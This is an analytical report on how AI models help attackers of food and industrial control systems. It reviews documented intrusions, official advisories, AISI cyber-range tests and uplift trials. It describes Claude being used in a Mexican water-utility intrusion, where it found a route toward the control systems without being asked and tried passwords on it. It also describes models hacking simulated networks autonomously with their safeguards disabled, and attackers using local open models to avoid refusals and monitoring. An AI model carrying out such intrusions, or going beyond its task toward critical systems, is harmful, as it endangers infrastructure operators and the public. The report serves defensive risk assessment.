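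Larger farms are less able to switch to manual work when automation fails. Barnes-Thornton and colleagues write that automation has let farms grow with less labour, and that in some places returning to traditional methods would now be infeasible. If milking a cow by hand takes ten minutes, one person would need more than 23 hours a day to milk 70 cows twice. A neighbour with a portable milking machine could milk them much faster, but probably couldn't manage a herd of a thousand. A large irrigated farm may have a similar problem, because valves are easy to open by hand but can be miles apart.

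Most dairy farms have not reached that point. NMPF thinks processors carry most of the risk because the average dairy farm has far fewer connected systems, although the number is growing. Farmers may also not know exactly what they have connected. The Food and Ag-ISAC warns that whoever keeps track of a company's computers often overlooks networked feeders and silo sensors.

Farms also need to be able to keep up manual work for as long as an outage lasts. An analyst told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that attacks in 2026 forced some American water utilities into "sustained manual operations", and a utility can usually spread that work over more people than a family farm can. Equipment that can run without its online service helps, and *AI-Driven Controlled Environment Agriculture as Resilient Infrastructure for U.S. Fresh-Produce Supply Chains* (2026) recommends that indoor farms keep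 local controls that work offline. Texas Dairy Matters' *Securing Texas Dairies Protecting Herd Health and Operations from Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests that dairies rehearse what they would do first if the screens in the milking parlour locked up and displayed a ransom demand. A rehearsal may reveal that nobody still working on the farm knows how to run the parlour by hand.

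## Has AI been used in real attacks on industrial control systems?

Attackers have used AI models in real intrusions. In one, a model pointed the intruder to a control system that the intruder apparently hadn't been looking for. But the AI-assisted part of the attack didn't demonstrably stop or damage a machine in any of the best-documented cases. Most of the "AI attacks on industry" in the news were preparation, failed attempts, or AI-written code that ran on ordinary office computers.

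### The Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. In late February, the firm Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, which showed heavy use of commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Gambit brought in Dragos, which sells operational technology (OT) security, to assess the threat to the utility's control systems, SecurityWeek reported.

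According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and did most of the technical work, while the GPT models processed the collected data and wrote reports in Spanish. In January 2026, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the control systems and the office computers, identified it as a valuable target and a likely way into the OT, and tried to guess its password. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever got into the OT. Nothing in its account suggests that the attack affected a pump or a valve.

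The case became well known because nobody had asked Claude to look for control systems. Jay Deen, a Dragos analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment" and began working out ways into the OT. This is somewhat less surprising given that the attacker had told Claude to explore the network and gather intelligence, which normally includes identifying the important machines.

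It is also hard to be sure how little the attacker knew. Dragos states in its introduction to the full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, that the attacker "had no meaningful OT knowledge". In its other account, Dragos is more careful and says only that the attacker "did not demonstrate" any. An expert who let Claude do the work might have left much the same files. Still, Dragos is probably right, because someone who had set out to attack a waterworks would probably have mentioned it to Claude.

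The evidence that the attacker used AI is unusually strong. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attacker's side, most of them AI-generated scripts, including one 17,000 lines long. Investigators usually see only the traces left on a victim's computers.

The evidence about how much the AI mattered is weaker. Dragos estimates that Claude cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours. This is an informed judgement, but nobody can rerun the intrusion without the model to check it. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) claims that the attackers could not have found their way towards the OT without AI. Dragos did not show this, and a competent human intruder who came across the same server might well have looked up what it was. "Strike" in the title is also too strong, since by the article's own account the attackers failed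 to breach the OT.

Dragos has a commercial interest in how people read the case. It concludes that passwords, firewalls and updates are no longer enough and that companies also need to monitor their OT networks, a service it sells. Yet in Monterrey the attempt on the OT failed at the login. Dragos also says that current models give attackers no new OT-specific abilities, and that it has not seen AI attack infrastructure autonomously in the way some people fear. Including these points suggests that Dragos is not only trying to frighten customers, so its facts deserve more trust than its advice on what to buy.

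The case matters for food companies because far more criminals understand IT than OT, as Dragos points out. Ransomware gangs already get into food companies' office networks, but most of them probably wouldn't recognise a server that connects to the bottling line. They could use an AI model to find out what the server does. They might still not attack the bottling line, since locking the office computers is often enough to get paid.

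### The US warning about factory controllers

On August 19, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A) that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs. The agencies list food and agriculture among the six most targeted sectors, along with manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and commercial facilities. This is the closest any official statement has come to saying that attackers are using AI against the food industry's controllers.

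The agencies mostly describe reconnaissance, in which attackers look for controllers they can reach and learn what those controllers do, and preparation, in which they test their tools or secure access for later. Sabotage, by contrast, means changing what a machine does in order to cause harm. The agencies judge that the activity is "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" to develop the ability to disrupt infrastructure. They warn that it could lead to damaged equipment and safety incidents, but report none. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* gives the same interpretation of the advisory, despite its alarming title.

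The agencies say the attackers have both read and altered data in controllers, possibly to test their tools or to prepare for something later. Depending on what the data controls, altering it could disrupt a machine even if the attacker only meant it as a test.

The agencies also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have found signs of it in the code, or they may have intelligence that they can't publish. They say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" that such tools require, but give no measurements. They don't name an attacker or say how many victims there were or how many of the targets were in the food industry. Outsiders therefore have to take the claim about AI largely on trust. A fair amount of trust is reasonable, since the agencies can see things that private researchers can't. But the many news stories about the advisory add no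 evidence, and neither does the press release from the NSA (2026), which summarises the same findings.

Siemens says the August advisory concerns a "potential" active threat, while the agencies say the risk is "not theoretical". The difference in tone is unsurprising, since Siemens has customers to reassure and the agencies want equipment owners to act quickly. But the company's timeline does show growing official concern, from an April 2026 advisory that listed Siemens controllers as possible targets to a July update that named one model as a specific target.

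The agencies say the attackers look for internet-exposed controllers that run old software or have weak passwords. Disconnecting controllers from the internet therefore protects a food company about as well whether a person or an AI wrote the script.

### AI-written code in the Polish attacks

The December 2025 attacks in Poland damaged industrial equipment, and AI probably wrote some of the code used in them, but that code was not in the same places as the damaged equipment.

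On December 29, attackers hit 30 wind and solar installations and a large heat and power plant. They damaged controllers at the renewable sites, which cut communication between the sites and the grid operator. They also attacked a manufacturing company with LazyWiper, a script that overwrites files. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber-response team, concludes in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that a large language model (LLM) probably generated most of the script.

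In the campaign that damaged Polish energy controllers, the hackers used AI for LazyWiper, which targeted the manufacturer's Windows computers. They damaged the controllers by other means, including corrupted firmware (the software built into a device). CERT Polska does not say that AI produced the corrupted firmware.

The attackers also hit a smaller heating plant that serves 50,000 people, and Polish authorities kept this attack quiet for months. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the operators responded quickly and the heating stayed on, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The published summary attributes the intrusion to a misconfigured OT network and a route into it that investigators had never seen in a real attack. It does not mention AI. The attack that stopped industrial machinery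 therefore seems to have relied less on AI than the one with the AI-written script.

LazyWiper shows one way AI can help attackers even when the code is unremarkable. Investigators often identify a group by habits in its code, but CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in this script and could not use it to attribute the attack. A saboteur who wants to avoid blame might find this more useful than better code.

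### Malware that doesn't work

On April 16, 2026, the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware that seems intended to sabotage Israeli desalination plants, partly by changing the amount of chlorine in the water. A week later, according to The Hacker News (2026), Dragos dismissed it as a poor attempt to make operational technology (OT) malware with an LLM.

The malware looks for programs and files supposedly used in desalination plants, but Dragos' *ZionSiphon* explains that their names are fictional. The malware's attempts to communicate with industrial equipment are also unrealistic. Dragos thinks the malware's developers would need months more work, and probably access to the victim's network, to learn how the plant operates. Some coverage had suggested that a small correction would make the malware dangerous. According to CyberScoop, Darktrace had also noted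 that its sample did not appear to work.

The case for AI authorship rests mainly on those invented names. In *ZionSiphon*, Nozomi Networks compares them to the generic answers an LLM might give if asked what a desalination plant's files were called. DomainTools also sees signs of LLM help in its *Threat Intelligence Report* but thinks people directed the work. It says the malware may have been partly propaganda, since the code contains political messages and cannot do what it threatens.

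AI help is the most likely explanation, but a person who knows nothing about desalination could also have made up the file names. The three companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all judged the same malware by similar clues. The malware is not known to have harmed any plant.

Analysts recognised the model's work in ZionSiphon by its mistakes, so the case doesn't show that AI-written OT malware is always bad. If a more careful attacker had checked the names against a real plant's documentation, the analysts would have had much less reason to suspect AI. Dragos says it regularly finds OT attack tools in collections of malware, some of them apparently LLM-generated, and that many don't work. Working tools may be harder to identify as AI-made.

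### What an AI developer can see

An AI company's records can show what attackers asked its model to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the report's cyber cases involves sabotaging a control system.

In the closest case, criminals broke into an energy company and then claimed that they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic suspects that they belonged to a data-theft group called ShinyHunters, but does not say that they ever controlled the chargers. Their claim is weak evidence that they were even able to.

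The report contains much stronger evidence of how AI helps attackers in ordinary computer networks. One French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations, including some in energy and manufacturing. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, but that AI let a few people do more work. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what a typical misuser achieves.

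In a broader study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69% had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which is often how an intruder gets from the office network to the factory's. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise.

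This study can't show how often people used Claude against controllers. The researchers sorted the activity with a widely used catalogue of attack methods from the research organisation MITRE, apparently with its lists for business networks and mobile phones. MITRE has a separate list for industrial control systems, which the US agencies used in their August advisory. An attack on a PLC could therefore be among the 832 accounts without being identifiable in the results.

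Guru and colleagues also discuss an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude carried out many stages of the intrusions with little human help. They say the attackers compromised "critical infrastructure targets". The phrase describes the kind of organisation the attackers broke into, not whether they reached its industrial control systems. For example, an attacker who reads the email on a power company's server has compromised such a target without affecting the turbines.

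Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open-source models to avoid monitoring. A military unit planning to spoil food in another country would have good reason to run a model on its own computers, where no AI company could see its prompts. The lack of sabotage cases in Anthropic's report is therefore decent evidence about careless criminals who use Claude, but weak evidence about the attackers most likely to want sabotage.

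### France's official view

In February 2026, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reported in *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* that it knew of no AI-aided cyberattack on a French organisation and had not identified any AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack on its own. However, it had repeatedly found websites, apparently made with AI, that hosted malicious software or collected information about potential victims. ANSSI may not have counted such websites as AI-aided attacks, or their targets may not have been French. A claim that no AI-aided attacks have occurred depends on how much help from AI counts.

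ANSSI also summarises findings from other AI developers. Google reported in January 2025 that users of its Gemini model included operators from at least ten hacking groups linked to Iran, twenty linked to China, nine to North Korea and three to Russia. In the Iranian cases ANSSI describes, the groups used Gemini to research experts and organisations. Microsoft found a group linked to China using AI to write deceptive emails. None of ANSSI's examples involves a control system.

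The agency also cautions that attackers' progress with AI is difficult to judge just by watching what they do to their targets. That caution applies to nearly all of this evidence.

ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025*, published in May 2026, describes hacktivists tampering with small industrial sites in the water and renewable energy sectors, where the controls were poorly secured and open to the internet. The water incidents that the agency handled caused no significant physical damage. In one, the attackers increased the flow of water by adjusting the valves, but the site had too little water for this to have much effect. ANSSI does not connect these incidents with AI. It says that pro-Russian groups such as Z-Pentest, which later claimed some of the attacks on European refrigeration, regularly exaggerate the effects of their attacks.

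The agency's claims about AI grew stronger between February and May. In February, ANSSI called it "plausible" that AI would significantly improve attackers' work. In May, it stated that AI "allows them to significantly increase" the level and number of their attacks, although it also called AI only "a potential accelerator" in the same review. The review's section on AI gives the fake websites as its example from ANSSI's own investigations, but they would not justify the stronger claim. ANSSI may know more than it published, but the May wording is not good evidence that AI-assisted sabotage had begun.

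### Has an attack on food equipment depended on AI?

No public evidence shows that any confirmed attack on food-sector equipment depended on AI, whether the target was fridges in France, irrigation controllers in Israel or milking robots in California. The US advisory is the best evidence that people are using AI to prepare attacks on food companies' controllers, but it does not identify a food company whose equipment they disrupted.

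An AI-written script would also not be enough to show that an attack depended on AI. Investigators would need reason to think that without the model, the attackers would have failed or never tried. The Mexican case comes closest to an attack that would never have been tried, because Claude found a target that the intruder apparently had no plan to attack. That attempt failed, and the public knows about Claude's role only because Gambit recovered the attacker's files. The utility's records alone might have shown only a long series of wrong passwords.

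## How much do language models add to an attacker's abilities?

The best AI models can now break into a well-secured simulated company network without human help. In a controlled trial published in November 2026, people with an AI model were more than four times as likely to reach the inner part of a network as people without one. Neither result comes from a food plant, and there seems to be no public trial of how much AI helps people tamper with industrial equipment.

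### How to measure uplift

Suppose an attacker's probability of success is p₀ without AI and p₁ with it. Absolute uplift is the difference, p₁ − p₀, and relative uplift is the ratio, p₁/p₀.

If AI raised an attacker's chance of getting into a well-protected plant's control network from 10% to 25%, the absolute uplift would be 15 percentage points and the relative uplift would be a factor of 2.5. If it raised the chance of getting into a controller that anyone on the internet can reach from 90% to 95%, the absolute uplift would be 5 points and the relative uplift would be a factor of about 1.06. In this example, AI makes a bigger difference to the harder attack on both measures, but the easier attack is still far more likely to work, so an owner who looked only at uplift might protect the wrong system first.

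Relative uplift can also make a tiny risk sound large. If an attacker's chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the relative uplift is 10, but the absolute uplift is 0.09 percentage points.

Neither measure includes the number of people who try. If N₀ people would each make one attempt without AI and N₁ people would with it, the expected number of successes changes from N₀p₀ to N₁p₁. On the hard task, 100 attackers would succeed about 10 times without AI and 25 times with it. On the easy task, 20 attackers would succeed about 18 times without AI and 19 times with it. But if AI led 200 people to try the easy task, they would succeed about 190 times, more than ten times the 18 successes expected without AI, even though the uplift per attacker would still be only 5 percentage points.

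This example is too simple, since people who attack only because AI makes it easy are probably less able than those who would have attacked anyway. But even if the 180 newcomers succeeded only half the time, they would add 90 successes. AI can also increase the number of attempts by letting existing attackers try many more targets.

Uplift experiments measure the chance that an attacker succeeds without a language model (p₀) and with one (p₁), but not how many people try, because researchers recruit the participants. This is a serious gap for equipment like the French refrigeration controllers, which were apparently easy to attack for anyone who knew about them.

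### What the evidence can show

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Researchers can put one in a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack skills, and count how often it reaches its goal. This shows roughly what someone could achieve by handing the whole job to the model. It doesn't measure uplift, because no person takes part, so there is no p₀.

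Controlled trials measure how much AI helps, because researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without it, so the groups should be similar in other ways. However, these trials are usually small, and participants work for hours rather than the weeks a determined attacker might spend. The model may also be out of date by the time the results appear.

Observed attacks involve real defenders and motives, but nobody can know what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the tools made attacks faster and cheaper but exploited no new kinds of weakness. The rise could mean that more people are attacking, that each attacker succeeds more often, or that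 investigators have become better at recognising the use of AI.

### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after their release, has published some of the most detailed results on agents working alone. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports AISI's tests from April 2026. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the steps into nine milestones so that partly completed attacks earn some credit.

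Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real company's because the model started with access to it, the designers had left a weak route to find, and nobody was defending it. The model also was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms.

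AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two of OpenAI's models got through it in every completed run.

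| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

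GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it might not always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. Even a 78% success rate would be very high against a network that experts had spent months securing.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared those five hours with the five months people spent building the range. That comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed to break into the network.

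At the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. Real attackers face other constraints, including the risk of arrest, but computing costs would hardly limit how many companies they could try to attack.

### How far to trust the Zero Energy result

Several test conditions made the attacks easier. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The range had automatic security software but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold in the company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked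 the latest updates.

Other conditions made the task harder for the models, which had no internet access and no person to guide them. A bigger budget or better supporting software might also have helped. The network's small size could have made the task harder or easier, because it offered fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do, but their success rate against real companies could well be lower, because some companies have staff who would notice and stop the intrusion.

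Zorz notes that AISI didn't test how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result doesn't measure uplift either. A beginner who could use GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, from the same starting position, should do about as well as the model did alone, provided the beginner could set it up and leave it to work. That would be a very large uplift, because a beginner's p₀ on such a network is presumably close to zero. An elite government team might have got in without the model, so the model could mostly save it time and money.

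### How fast the models are improving

In April, the best model AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a weakly defended network with a planted attack route. In AISI's November test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on a much better defended network with no planted route. AISI can't say exactly how much harder the second network is, so these results don't show how fast models are improving.

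Comparing models on the same range gives clearer evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI cautions that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Even so, the two Astra models together succeeded in all 23 of their attempts, and that difference is too large to be luck.

The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, also found a large gap between two of these models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). GPT-6 Astra still failed most of these challenges, so its perfect score on Zero Energy doesn't mean it can break into every system.

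AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

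The trend in these estimates is clearly upward, but the exact doubling time is uncertain. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure their limit. AISI also capped how much text each model could process, so the results understate what the models can do with more resources.

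### Tests on simulated industrial systems

There is much less public evidence about attacks on industrial equipment. AISI's Cooling Tower range focuses on operational technology (OT). Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the model got stuck in the office-computer part, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack machinery. In May, AISI reported that the newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

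That result shows that AI agents can attack more than office networks. It is less clear how much the model understood about the cooling process, because a count of completed runs does not separate the ability to reach a controller from the knowledge needed to do damage with it. A real plant also has undocumented modifications, worn parts and staff who may override the controls by hand, and no simulation can include all of these.

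Zero Energy doesn't settle the matter either. Despite its name, it simulates only an IT network. The models had to gain administrative control of some of its computers, but they didn't have to operate a machine or get past a safety device.

AI agents have also scored well in contests on industrial security. These contests consist mostly of separate puzzles, such as analysing malware or network records, so they test useful knowledge but not the ability to disrupt a factory process.

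*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added an AI defender to some of its simulations. The AI attacker took over a company network both with and without a defender. In a simulation of military systems and critical infrastructure, the attacker eventually won without a defender, but took over none of the 15 computers when one was present.

The second comparison makes the defender look more effective than the evidence supports. The attacker had about 48 hours over four sessions without a defender, but less than seven hours in a single session with one. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took over three computers in about four hours. The defender probably helped, but one short run can't show whether it would have remained effective for two days.

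Older forecasts were that AI would help skilled attackers of industrial systems most. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would reduce advanced attackers' failures but not help less skilled attackers. This may still be true of that technique, but a language model that explains unfamiliar equipment in plain words is a different kind of help and probably more useful to a beginner. The Mexican water utility case doesn't show that such help is enough, because the attempt on the control system failed.

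### Trials with people

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much AI models help hackers. The researchers matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They gave an AI model to one person in each pair, chosen at random. Everyone then had eight hours to find as many security problems as possible in identical copies of a simulated network.

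All 40 participants got into the outer part of the network, which was open to outside connections, so AI provided no uplift on that step. The inner part was much harder. There, 13 of the 20 people with AI (65%) found a security problem, compared with 3 of the 20 without it (15%). This is an absolute uplift of 50 percentage points and a relative uplift of 4.3x.

A gap this large is very unlikely to be luck, but with 20 people in each group, the true absolute uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70 points.

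People with AI also found more problems in total, an average of 15.3 against 5.6 for those without it, and did better than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the highest individual score came from someone working without AI, which suggests that a very skilled person can still outperform everyone who has it. The result doesn't show how that person would have done with AI.

The trial also shows why tests of an agent alone can mislead. Yu and colleagues ran the same AI model on the network without a person. It found 22 problems, more than the average participant in either group, but never reached the inner network, so people and AI together got further than the AI alone. The participants stepped in 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, most often to tell the model what to do next. The AI-only test was a single run of one model, though, and the Zero Energy results suggest that stronger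 models need less guidance.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Sixty said they usually give an AI model a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps, but 46 of those 60 still had to intervene.

AI led more people to attack computers they had no permission to touch. Of the 20 people who had AI, 15 did this, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. The AI group made 505 such attempts, most of them by four people, and the other group made 8. In a simulated network, such an attack only breaks the rules, but in a factory it could accidentally stop a machine, even if the intruder wanted only to steal data.

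The participants were not complete beginners, and there seems to be no comparable public trial of novices attacking control systems. A biology trial gives some idea of what one might find. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI got over 17% of questions and tasks right, about 3.5 times the rate of novices with only ordinary internet access (about 5%).

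The biology researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure appears to be an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so when AI helps, the odds ratio is larger than the relative uplift, p₁/p₀. The difference is small here but would be much larger for an easy task. For example, if AI raised the chance of success from 90% to 95%, the odds ratio would be 2.1 and the relative uplift only 1.06.

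The biology trial's method is useful here because it compares AI with the internet, which a beginner would otherwise use. Its results apply less well to hacking, because a hacker can often see at once whether an attempt has worked and try again, so a model's mistakes matter less. The results may apply better to tampering with food equipment, where the effects can take hours to appear and a mistake may alert the staff.

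### From a test to a food plant

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI described a sceptical response to Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests, and its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about the Astra models, which are far more capable, or about downloadable models that catch up later.

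The Zero Energy result may not carry over to a large food company, mainly because it involved no human defenders, whereas such a company may have a security team that watches its network day and night. The NCSC finds that the AI attack tools now in use are "noisy", meaning easy to detect, although future ones may be harder to detect.

The test had no security team, which makes it more realistic for a small dairy or farm, since they rarely have one either. Many small food businesses also have older software and weaker internal barriers than Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would last longer than a single night, but a hidden intruder is harder to notice than the overheating freezers that went unnoticed for hours in the French shops.

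Unfamiliar equipment is a bigger obstacle. Zero Energy runs on Windows, which many people have written about at length. A food plant may have a 20-year-old programmable logic controller (PLC) running a program that one engineer wrote and nobody documented. A model could read the maker's manual, but the manual wouldn't explain what that plant does with each signal.

But obscurity gives less protection than it used to. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that AI has found flaws in the software inside connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could. Finding such a flaw helps an attacker get into a device, but the attacker must still work out how to use the device to do harm.

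Experiments are also riskier in a plant than in a cyber range. The Astra models got through Zero Energy partly by forming and testing hypotheses, and they lost only time when a test failed. An attacker who experimented with a pasteuriser might trip its safety device and stop the line, which would bring an engineer to investigate. That might suit an attacker who only wanted to stop production, so the risk of tripping the device protects food safety better than it protects output.

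Safeguards reduce how much public models help attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can try many times, so the share who get help from Astra could be higher than the 8.5% of requests that got through. But an attack may need many useful answers, and repeated attempts can get an account banned.

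People can also avoid these safeguards by downloading an open model and running it themselves. Yu and colleagues gave their participants one such model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly because it rarely refused to help with authorised testing. It still provided an absolute uplift of 50 points, which the safeguards on Astra wouldn't have prevented.

DeepSeek's model couldn't reach the inner network without a person's help, whereas Astra took over Zero Energy alone. The two networks were different, so this isn't a direct comparison of the models, but it suggests that restricting the strongest models matters most against attackers who couldn't do the work themselves. These attackers lack the skill to guide an open model, so it is a poor substitute for them, at least until open models can do what Astra does now.

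## Does AI help attackers of food systems more than defenders?

AI models found tens of thousands of possible software flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have used very few of them. That favours defenders, but food companies benefit less than most because much of their equipment gets fixes late or never. AI probably helps defenders more than attackers in the online services and newer software that food companies use, but helps attackers more when the target is a small firm or an old controller.

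### How the balance changes with effort

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines the balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. It treats an attack's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. One of its measures divides D by the smallest A that would give the attacker a chosen level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. For example, if a dairy spends $1 million on security and an attacker needs to spend $250,000 to get in, the ratio is 4.

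Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this ratio depends on how much the two sides spend. For example, a wall along half of a border does little good because an invader can go round it, but a wall along the whole border may stop the invasion. Some earlier definitions implied that the ratio is fixed, so that doubling both budgets would change nothing.

Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker then has, on average, A × (N − D)/N zero-days. The table's first row of results applies this formula to a system with ten flaws.

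| Flaws that each side finds | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the attacker can use if the owner installs every fix | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flaws the attacker can use if the owner installs half the fixes | 0.95 | 2.55 | 3.75 | 4.55 | 4.95 | 5 |

If an attacker and a defender each find only one flaw, they have probably found different ones, so the attacker can still exploit the one it found. As both sides find more flaws, the attacker gains at first, but eventually the defender has found nearly all of them and little is left to exploit. An AI model that makes both sides better at finding flaws has the same effect as raising both budgets, so it could help attackers for some years and defenders after that.

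Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. That is reasonable for a company that repairs its own website but not for a factory that waits months for a maintenance stop. In the last row, the owner installs only half the fixes. The attacker then keeps gaining as both sides improve, and five flaws still work when they both know about all ten. The attacker also keeps gaining if the owner installs fewer than half.

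Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. They note that automated tools may find the same flaws, which would favour defenders. There is some sign of this. VulnCheck, which tracks the flaws attackers use, found 18 cases in which a flaw discovered by Anthropic's models already had a fix before Anthropic reported it. In those cases the overlap was among people trying to fix software, but an attacker with a similar model would presumably find many of the same flaws. A food company benefits from the overlap only if it installs the fix.

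The model also leaves out new flaws, and AI is adding them. Sivesind (2026) writes in *Perishable Security* that small food businesses are using AI tools to build applications faster than they can secure them.

### Time at risk

A second simple model adds time, counting days from when a flaw becomes public. The time at risk is the day the owner installs the fix minus the day an exploit (a working way to use the flaw) first exists.

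Suppose an exploit first appears on day 10 and a plant installs the fix on day 90. The plant is at risk for 80 days. If AI makes the exploit available on day 1, that period grows to 89 days. If AI also helps the plant install the fix on day 30, the period falls to 29 days.

Slow patching matters more than fast exploitation in this example. Attackers already took only ten days, so speeding them up can add at most ten days of risk, while the plant can remove up to 80 by patching sooner.

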